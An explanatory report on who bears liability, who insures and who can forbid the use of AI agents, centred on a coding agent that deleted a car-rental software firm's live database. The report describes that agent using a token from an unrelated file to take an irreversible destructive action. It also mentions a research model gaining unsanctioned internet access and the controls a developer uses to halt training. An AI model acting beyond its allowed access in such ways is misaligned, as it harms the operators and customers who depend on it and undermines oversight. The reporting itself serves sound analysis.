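After a crash with a Waymo, the injured person can claim against one company. With an AI agent, one company usually trains the model, another builds it into a tool, and a third uses the tool, often on a fourth company's computers. The contracts between these companies usually limit their liability to one another.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

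PocketOS is a small firm that makes software for bookings, payments and customer records, mostly for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The firm's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

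1. The agent ran into a login credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. It needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
3. The token worked for every operation on the account, so one command deleted the live database. This took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.
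4. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, and PocketOS contacted lawyers.

Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the command carried a valid token, so Railway's system ran it as it would have run an engineer's script. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, and Railway has since extended that delay to deletions made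 by programs.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Railway replied that it did offer narrower tokens, but admitted that its set-up process had not made the choice obvious. This dispute could decide how a court divides the blame.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession. A language model writes such an explanation when someone asks for it, and the text may not describe what caused the deletion, so the record of commands is better evidence.

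| Claim | Likely basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rental firms against PocketOS | Contract for a working booking service | Limits on damages in the contract |
| PocketOS against Cursor's maker | Contract, and its advertised safeguards | PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it |
| PocketOS against Railway | Contract, and a deletion with no undo | The token was valid, and Railway recovered the data |
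| PocketOS against Anthropic | Negligence or product liability | The loss is purely financial, and PocketOS probably bought the model through Cursor |

### "The AI did it" is not a defence

The rental firms have the simplest claim, because they paid PocketOS for a service and lost it for a weekend. PocketOS probably could not defend itself by blaming the agent. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

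The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot gave information, whereas PocketOS's agent took an action. But the reasoning easily extends to actions, since a company that is responsible for what its software tells customers can also expect to be responsible for harm the software does to them.

California has put a similar rule into a statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still use other defences, such as arguing that something else caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the claimant was partly at fault. If AB 316 applied to the PocketOS case, Cursor's maker could not blame the agent's independence, but it could point to the token in the unrelated file. The claimant would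 still have to prove negligence, a defect or a broken contract.

The foreseeability defence is getting weaker. Courts generally ask whether a company should have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, given the published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, any company using an agent should now know that such harm can happen. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is a foreseeable risk. Crane could say in April 2026 that the deletion came as a surprise, but a company that loses its customers' data in the same way next year will find it harder to say so.

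### Forty printers instead of one

A mistaken order raises a different question, because the other party has done nothing wrong. Suppose the office agent is asked to replace one broken printer but orders forty, and the shop wants to be paid.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every U.S. state except New York has adopted, allows computer programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for programs whose actions are legally attributable to the person they would bind. An office whose AI agent orders forty printers from a shop therefore probably owes the shop for them.

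A firm whose AI agent orders the wrong thing might escape the contract under the older law of mistake, which can release a buyer if the seller knew or should have known about the error. An order for forty printers from an office of five people might qualify, but an order for two probably would not. The 1999 act also lets an individual cancel after a slip with somebody else's automated system, if the system gave no chance to correct it. That helps a person who mistypes a quantity on a shop's website, but not a firm whose own agent made the error.

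The shop will usually take back the extra 39 printers. The rule matters more for shares, flights or fresh food, which may have lost their value by the time somebody notices. The outcome is also less clear when an agent goes beyond its instructions. The programs of 1999 mostly followed fixed rules that their owners had chosen, whereas a modern agent may pick a supplier and accept terms that nobody in the office had considered. Under the statutes, ordinary law determines whether such an order still counts as the office's own.

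An agent that waits for a person to approve the order avoids most of this, because the person then makes the purchase. Similarly, the driver of a supervised car stays responsible for the driving.

### Can the claim reach the developer?

A firm that has paid for its agent's mistake will want to recover the money from the companies that built the agent, but their contracts are the first obstacle. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Business contracts often tie the cap to fees too. Under a cap of 12 months' fees, a firm that pays $200 a month for an agent could recover at most $2,400, even if the agent's mistake cost it $1 million.

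A second obstacle to claims outside the contract is that American courts generally do not award damages for purely financial losses in negligence or product liability cases. The van driver injured in a car crash can sue a carmaker without ever having dealt with it, but a rental firm that lost its bookings has only lost money. Liability for agents therefore depends much more on contracts than liability for cars does, and the software companies usually write the contracts.

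Such caps protect a company less against a claim that it misled its customers. Crane pointed out that Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems. The argument about Tesla's marketing at the Florida Autopilot trial was similar. Crane's case is weaker in one respect, because a software business should know not to rely on one safeguard.

People who never agreed to the contract may also be able to sue a software company directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed. "Agent" here has its legal meaning,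 a person or company that acts for another, and refers to Workday, not the software.

In May 2025, the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday said that its software had handled 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period. Both orders cover who may sue and on what grounds, but not whether the software discriminated against anyone. Mobley's theory rests on discrimination statutes, so it would not help PocketOS.

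In a newer case, California sued a developer, OpenAI, on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, according to Blycha and colleagues. One of the alleged attacks, in July, involved Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. If California wins, developers will have a reason to fear liability that their terms of use cannot limit, because a cap in a customer contract does not apply to a state suing to protect the public.

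### What Europe's new rules cover

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. The victim has to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in some complex cases they can presume that a defect existed or caused the harm. They also have to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when judging whether it is defective. A maker cannot exclude this liability through its terms of use.

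These rules are stronger than anything PocketOS could use in the United States, but they would not help it either, because the directive compensates only individuals and does not cover data used for professional purposes. A family whose agent erased its photographs might have a claim, but a car-rental firm that lost its bookings would not. The directive also does not cover a wrong order by an agent, since wasted money is not an injury or damage to property.

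In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the remaining cases. It would have helped claimants who had to prove fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's failure had caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses that lose money through an agent in Europe therefore have to rely on their contracts and on national law.

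Some lawyers want to go further and make whoever deploys an agent strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. Blycha and colleagues say this is still an open question. They warn that companies may stop using agents if lawmakers impose strict liability before companies have a way to manage and insure the exposure. They propose registering each agent to a legally responsible person, under a scheme they designed. This gives them an interest in finding the present system inadequate, but their point about insurance does not depend on the scheme.

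### What AI companies tell investors

Companies have to tell investors about risks that their advertising leaves out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with company filings, quotes a January 2024 annual report, apparently from Google's parent, Alphabet. In it, the company warned that "unintended consequences, uses, or customization" of its AI tools could lead to lawsuits. The quoted passages do not mention agents.

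Anthropic, whose model was running when PocketOS lost its data, has been more specific. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the prospectus warned that agents could expose the company to large and unpredictable claims if they caused harm while acting for users. The prospectus also said it was uncertain who would be responsible for an agent's actions and how far contracts would protect the company.

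Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Sellers also reported that Anthropic has given some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit, and that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to list everything that could go wrong and seldom say how likely it is. The warning about contracts is still informative, because Anthropic has a strong incentive to believe that its terms of use would protect it. The uncapped indemnities also show that a large customer can negotiate better protection than a small one. But AI companies usually give indemnities for copyright claims, which would not help a firm whose agent had deleted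 its database.

### Which policy would pay?

A firm like PocketOS might hold several kinds of insurance, each designed for a different kind of loss, but none clearly covers a mistake made by an AI agent.

| Policy | What it usually pays for | A deletion like PocketOS's |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Data recovery, lost business and legal costs after a security event | Depends on whether the agent's use of a stray token counts as unauthorised access |
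| Professional liability | Customers' claims that a service failed | The closest fit for the rental firms' claims, unless the policy excludes AI |
| General liability | Injuries, damage to physical property, and harms such as defamation | Probably nothing, because the standard form does not treat data as physical property |
| Specialist AI | Errors by the AI itself, as the policy defines them | Possibly, if the definition includes actions as well as wrong answers |

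Most cyber insurance policies are written with break-ins in mind. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the specialist AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of a credential. The report, published in Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security holes. The agent exploits one of the holes, moves through the system and exposes private data. The result is much like a hack, but the company had given the agent access. The PocketOS case is less clear, because PocketOS had allowed the agent to work on its code but had created the token for something else.

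Insurers have not clearly settled how they will cover losses involving AI. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM described four such losses: a payment fraud using faked audio or video, a data breach, a defective AI output that harms someone else, and a failure at a major AI provider. They wrote that each would involve different policies but, as Hinton (2026) pointed out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, did not specify which.

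### The exclusions of 2026

Most older policies do not mention AI, so they may cover losses it causes even though the insurer did not charge for the risk. Insurers call this silent cover. Verisk's Insurance Services Office drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability policies are based. In January 2026, it introduced three optional clauses that remove cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes what each clause removes.

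| Clause | Cover it removes | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop's chatbot recommends a dangerous mix of cleaning products |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and finished work | A heater with AI-written control software starts a fire |

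None of the three exclusions mentions agents, but they define generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. That definition almost certainly covers an agent built on a language model. The exclusions would make little difference to PocketOS, because a general liability policy would probably not have paid for lost data anyway. They matter more when an agent's mistake injures someone or damages physical property.

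The phrase "arising out of" will cause arguments. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of an AI camera system that passes a run of defective parts before anybody notices, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. A system that only accepts or rejects parts might not count as generative. But if a chatbot helped an engineer write the camera's software, the insurer might argue that the claim still arose out of generative AI.

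It is unclear how many policies contain the new clauses. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them, and she expected adoption to follow soon. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking permission for AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them then. By November 2026, Lucas reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients had not checked their cover.

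Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly not excluded AI. Reuters spoke to eight executives in August 2026 and found that insurers, including Beazley, QBE and MSIG, were reviewing their wording, mainly to clarify how policies apply to AI. QBE's head of cyber insurance called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", and said that QBE's cyber policies still cover ordinary cyber incidents caused by AI. In September, Beazley added a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related attacks to its cyber policy, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026).

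QBE's answer does not help much when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision. Reuters reported that some insurers may classify this as a non-cyber event. The purchase of the forty printers would be such a case, since nobody hacked anything and the agent had permission to buy.

### Is the risk too hard to price?

Insurers may be adding these exclusions because they cannot price the risk, or because they want to sell separate cover for it. Cyber insurance is the usual precedent for the second explanation. According to Lyons, insurers found about twenty years ago that their ordinary policies were covering hacks they had not priced in. They added exclusions and built a separate market, which was worth nearly $15 billion last year and will reach about $28 billion by 2030 on Munich Re's estimate. Lyons sees the same pattern in AI, but moving faster.

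Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL already sell specialist policies for AI risks such as false output, poor performance and copyright infringement, Reuters reported. These are mostly risks of a model giving wrong answers, so a firm worried about an agent's deletions or bad purchases would need to check whether its policy covers actions the agent takes.

Insurance for AI agents is difficult to price, partly because insurers have few claims to learn from. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). There is also no agreed unit for measuring an agent's work, whereas Waymo's insurers can count miles.

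Like driving software, AI agents change too quickly for old claims to be a good guide to future ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. If that continued, an agent at the end of a one-year policy could handle tasks eight times as long as at the start. The paper suggests testing each agent before insuring it, much as insurers use simulated attacks to judge a company's computer security, and using its scores in place of the missing claims history.

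Testing does not remove the risk that many firms suffer the same loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms against a loss of $100,000 each, and each firm has a 1% chance of that loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million, and will pay between $8 million and $12 million in most years. Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that causes the loss at every firm. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. If it collected $15 million a year in premiums, it would need 67 years to save $1 billion.

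Actual agents fall between these cases, since firms use a model in different ways and one fault would not harm them all equally. But Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Waymo's shared software carries a similar risk, but Waymo can stop its cars, while an insurer cannot switch off its customers' agents.

Trout and colleagues think companies could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers shared incident data and agreed on standards. Many of them would profit from this market, since the lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and the co-authors include staff of QBE and the broker Aon. However, they advise insurers to exclude losses that pile up across too many customers for insurers to handle yet, such as those from a failure at a model provider.

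The two explanations probably apply to different losses. Insurers already cover some ordinary mistakes and have an obvious reason to sell more of this cover as claims accumulate. Doyle's remark also suggests that heavy losses are not driving them away. An event that hits thousands of firms at once is much closer to uninsurable, at least for now. Cyber insurance developed in a similar way. The market was already large when Lloyd's of London began requiring its insurers, in 2023, to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies.

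The move to separate cover may also be less smooth than it was for cyber. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* warns that the approach used for cyber may not work again. Swift (2026) reported in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* that existing policies were expected to absorb a few large AI losses first. Marsh's executives doubt that the exclusions can be applied cleanly, because AI will often be one cause among several. Marsh earns its money by arranging cover, so it has a reason to oppose exclusions, but the PocketOS case supports its point. The deletion required a careless AI agent, a token with excessive permissions and a system with no way to undo the deletion.

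A lack of cover could slow the use of agents, though the evidence for this is indirect. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI over fears of errors and malfunctions, and over 90% wanted insurance for it. Insurance would only partly relieve those fears, and almost anyone would say they want more insurance before seeing the price.

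For the largest losses from AI, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the model developers and government backing like that for terrorism insurance. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001, and the lack of cover held up construction and grounded aircraft. Insurers returned after Congress agreed in 2002 to share the cost of future attacks.

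## Who can refuse an AI agent permission to act?

Few people or organisations can forbid the use of an AI agent. An insurer can make one expensive to use, but cannot forbid anyone to use it. A company needs no licence to sell an agent that books trains, writes software or orders printers, and its customers need none to use it. The table groups the exceptions by who can refuse permission.

| Who can refuse | Example | How the refusal works |
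|---|---|---|
| Regulators of licensed professions | Utah's prescription pilots | Prior permission, which the state can withdraw at any time |
| Regulators of licensed professions | Illinois's limits on AI therapy | A ban, with fines afterwards |
| Owners of websites and accounts | Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent | A technical block, or a lawsuit afterwards |
| Governments | The EU's rules for high-risk AI | The maker's own assessment before sale, then fines or withdrawal |
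| Governments | Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Penalties afterwards |
| Developers | OpenAI's release reviews and pauses | Prior permission inside the company, and withdrawal |

### Prescriptions in Utah

American law lets only licensed professionals prescribe drugs, so a chatbot that renews prescriptions needs an exception. In 2024, Utah's legislature set up an office that can grant one by relaxing a state rule for one company and one product, at first for no more than 12 months. The agency that regulates the profession must also approve the exception, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

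Doctronic, a start-up with a medical chatbot, signed the first agreement for a medical use in October 2025 and launched its service in January 2026. A renewal takes five steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database.
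4. The chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works.
5. The system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor if something conflicts.

Doctronic's AI may renew about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances, but may not start a new drug or change a dose. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, the state's licensing division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice, or against the doctors whose names go on the renewals. Patients keep every right to sue. Doctronic must insure itself against malpractice by the AI or set aside its own money for it, and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

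Doctronic starts under full supervision, much as Waymo had to test with a safety driver in California before it could test without one. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third, doctors check a random sample. Doctronic could originally apply to leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 in each group of drugs.

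Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months into the programme. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and the doctors thought 31% of those referrals were overly cautious. So out of every 100 requests, the doctors wanted more information on six or seven that the system would have renewed, and would have renewed about nine that it referred to them. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review.

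Utah's medical licensing board opposed the pilot. Its head, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues learned of it from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, and the state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the board is only advisory. Similarly, San Francisco could object to Waymo's permit in 2023 but not block it. Utah has since formed a working group with the board and now consults it on new proposals.

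Utah can waive only its own rules. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some experts think Doctronic's software counts as one. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. That signal is much weaker than a permit, because the FDA could change its mind and the Utah agreement would not protect Doctronic if it did.

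In the autumn of 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's system issue first prescriptions, but only for acne creams and similar topical treatments for adults whose acne is not severe. Doctors must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 500 after the system issues them, and then check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told the publication that the pilot raises the same unanswered questions about the FDA.

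Utah can also withdraw part of its permission. If a serious medical harm or system failure occurs in a pilot like Nolla's, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every prescription. In 2023, California's DMV similarly suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let the company keep testing with a safety driver.

### Therapy and legal advice

Illinois treated therapy much more strictly. A state law of August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. An AI company cannot apply for an exception as Doctronic did in Utah, even if it has good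 evidence that its system is safe.

The Illinois law leaves a large gap, because a general chatbot can talk to an unhappy person for hours without anyone calling it therapy. Utah addressed that kind of product in a 2025 law, which lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they tell users they are talking to a machine and limit what they do with personal information.

Lawyers also have a licensed monopoly, and their regulators have mostly defended it with threats. In January 2023 Joshua Browder, the founder of DoNotPay, planned to have a chatbot coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. He dropped the plan after, by his account, state bar officials warned that he could go to jail. The Federal Trade Commission later accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. The case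 did not decide whether software may give legal advice. People can still use a chatbot to draft their own court papers, and a lawyer can use one and sign the result.

### Amazon and the shopping agent

A shop can refuse an agent even where no law requires a licence. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose built-in assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to give its assistant a distinctive "user-agent string", the short text that identifies a browser to a website. With that label, Amazon could have recognised the assistant and blocked it.

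Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. The judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that it did not matter whether customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had collected there, Ticong reported in *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

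The injunction kept the assistant out of Amazon only briefly, if at all. The judge delayed it for seven days so Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then suspended it during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents.

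When a customer asks Perplexity's assistant to find something, it takes screenshots in the customer's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. The judges therefore concluded that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). In their view, the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The case then went back to the lower court, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

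Amazon has therefore lost one legal means of stopping the agent, at least for now, but it can still try to detect and block it, or argue that it breaks the store's terms of service. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no general rule for agents. An agent that ran entirely on its maker's servers, with a stored password and nobody watching, would be a harder case, because it would be less natural to say that the customer was using the website.

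The ruling treats the customer as the one using Amazon, much as traffic law treats the person supervising a car as its driver. This probably helps makers of shopping agents with liability as well as permission, because the customer is then also the obvious person to pay for a mistaken order.

Banks were already refusing outside programs before AI agents existed. In 2019, new security measures at PNC, a large American bank, stopped many customers from linking their accounts to the payment app Venmo through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. JPMorgan Chase later decided to charge such companies for access, and Plaid agreed to pay in 2025. Neither dispute was about AI, but an agent that logs in with a customer's password faces the same defences, such as checks on unfamiliar devices and codes sent to the customer's phone. A bank also has a better reason than a shop to refuse,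 since it may have to refund payments the customer did not authorise, and a customer's program looks much like a thief's if both have the right password.

### The European Union's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general system of approval for AI, but it requires little of most agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that most of its duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, such as machinery, or a safety component of one, or if its maker intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education, hiring or the administration of justice. An agent that decides which job applicants get an interview would be high-risk, but one that buys printers would not.

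The maker of a high-risk system has to assess it against the EU AI Act's requirements before selling it. In most of the sensitive areas the maker does this itself, without official approval, much as American carmakers certify their own vehicles. National authorities can later order the system off the market or fine the company. These rules are stricter than the American approach to AI, but a maker that is satisfied with its own assessment can choose its launch date, which Waymo could not do in California.

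These duties have not started to apply. The EU postponed them in 2026, and both new dates come from the same amendment.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act fits agents badly. Legislators wrote it for systems whose uses and risks stay much the same after release, and for companies with clearly separate roles. A general office agent might order printers in the morning and sort job applications in the afternoon. A firm that uses it to sort applications can take on the maker's duties under the Act without knowing it.

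The EU AI Act does place duties on the makers of the general-purpose models that agents run on, with additional duties if a model could cause harm on a large scale. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and its provisions on misuse and cybersecurity are much stricter than the Act's.

### State laws on the largest developers

Three American states regulate the companies that train the most powerful models, and none of them requires a permit before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these companies to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation,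 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York has opened a register for these developers, but they do not need the state's approval to release a model.

A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can embarrass a company but cannot withhold permission to release a model, as the CPUC withheld permission for Waymo to charge fares.

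These laws would have done little about the agent that deleted PocketOS's bookings. They apply to Anthropic, which trained the model, but not to the maker of Cursor or to PocketOS. The deletion was also probably too small to count as a reportable incident, because the laws are aimed at catastrophes. States can still sue under their general powers, as California did with OpenAI in November, but that suit too came after the alleged harm.

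### OpenAI's pauses and reviews

A developer can refuse its own agent permission to act before any customer sees it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Both times, OpenAI in effect withdrew permission it had already given.

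In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has a central system that can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before OpenAI's own staff may use it and another before release. Staff support these decisions with safety cases, which California now also requires from makers of driverless cars.

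The reviews are a form of prior permission, but OpenAI both requests the permission and grants it. It knows more about its models than an outside official could, which is one of Shavell's reasons for leaving a decision to the company. But it loses sales whenever it refuses, while a competitor with looser standards may not. Outsiders can work out from public records how long the CPUC took to approve Waymo's fares, but only OpenAI knows how long a model waits for its review. Arizona's light rules also left the judgement to the companies, and Waymo was cautious but Uber was not.

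### How agents differ from cars

A state can keep a robotaxi out because the car has to use the state's roads. New York did this to Waymo by leaving its law unchanged. An agent may run on a server in another country and its customers can be anywhere, so a state that wants to refuse it needs a company that will check where its customers live. Utah's pilots work this way because Doctronic verifies each patient's identity and may renew prescriptions only for Utah residents. The Illinois therapy law would be much harder to enforce against a foreign chatbot company with no office in the state.

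Agents also spread faster than driverless cars once they have permission. Waymo had to buy and equip every car it added, so its fleet grew over years and officials could watch it grow. A developer can offer an approved agent to a million customers the next day, and a fault would reach all of them. Utah limits numbers at the start for this reason, with Nolla's stages set at 100 and 500 patients. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can withdraw it just as quickly, but nobody can switch off every copy once people have downloaded the model to their own computers.

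So far, agents' mistakes have mostly cost people money, which gives officials less reason to demand permission in advance. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business in its office. The model sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. No official had approved either experiment, and few people would want officials to. Prescriptions are different because a mistake can injure the patient, and Utah requires doctors, drug lists and stages for them. An agent controlling a power station or a surgical robot could also injure people, as a driverless car can.

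The largest difference from driverless cars may be that people can often use a refused agent under their own name. Comet's assistant shops through the customer's account, and a lawyer can sign what a chatbot wrote. An employer's ban may not work either. Blycha and colleagues believe that agents are now used in most organisations without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, though they give no figures. A refused robotaxi can also operate with a person at the wheel, as Tesla's test cars do in New York, but that person must be in the car for every mile, so the company saves nothing on wages.

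Supervising an AI agent can be much cheaper than supervising a driverless car. If a doctor needed two minutes to check a prescription renewal, one doctor could approve 30 an hour. At $150 an hour, that would add $5 to each renewal. Requiring a doctor's approval would therefore slow Doctronic far less than requiring a driver slows Waymo. The advantage disappears if checking takes as long as the work itself, as it might when a lawyer has to read a long contract line by line.

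When each approval takes little time, supervisors are also tempted to stop checking. A doctor who approves 240 renewals a day, nearly all of them correct, has little reason to read the next one carefully. Rafaela Vasquez was in a similar position in Uber's test car in Tempe. If a doctor approved a dangerous renewal without reading it, the state could still hold a licensed person responsible, but the patient would have been no safer than if the system had acted alone.

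## What do forecasts of AI agents assume about the law?

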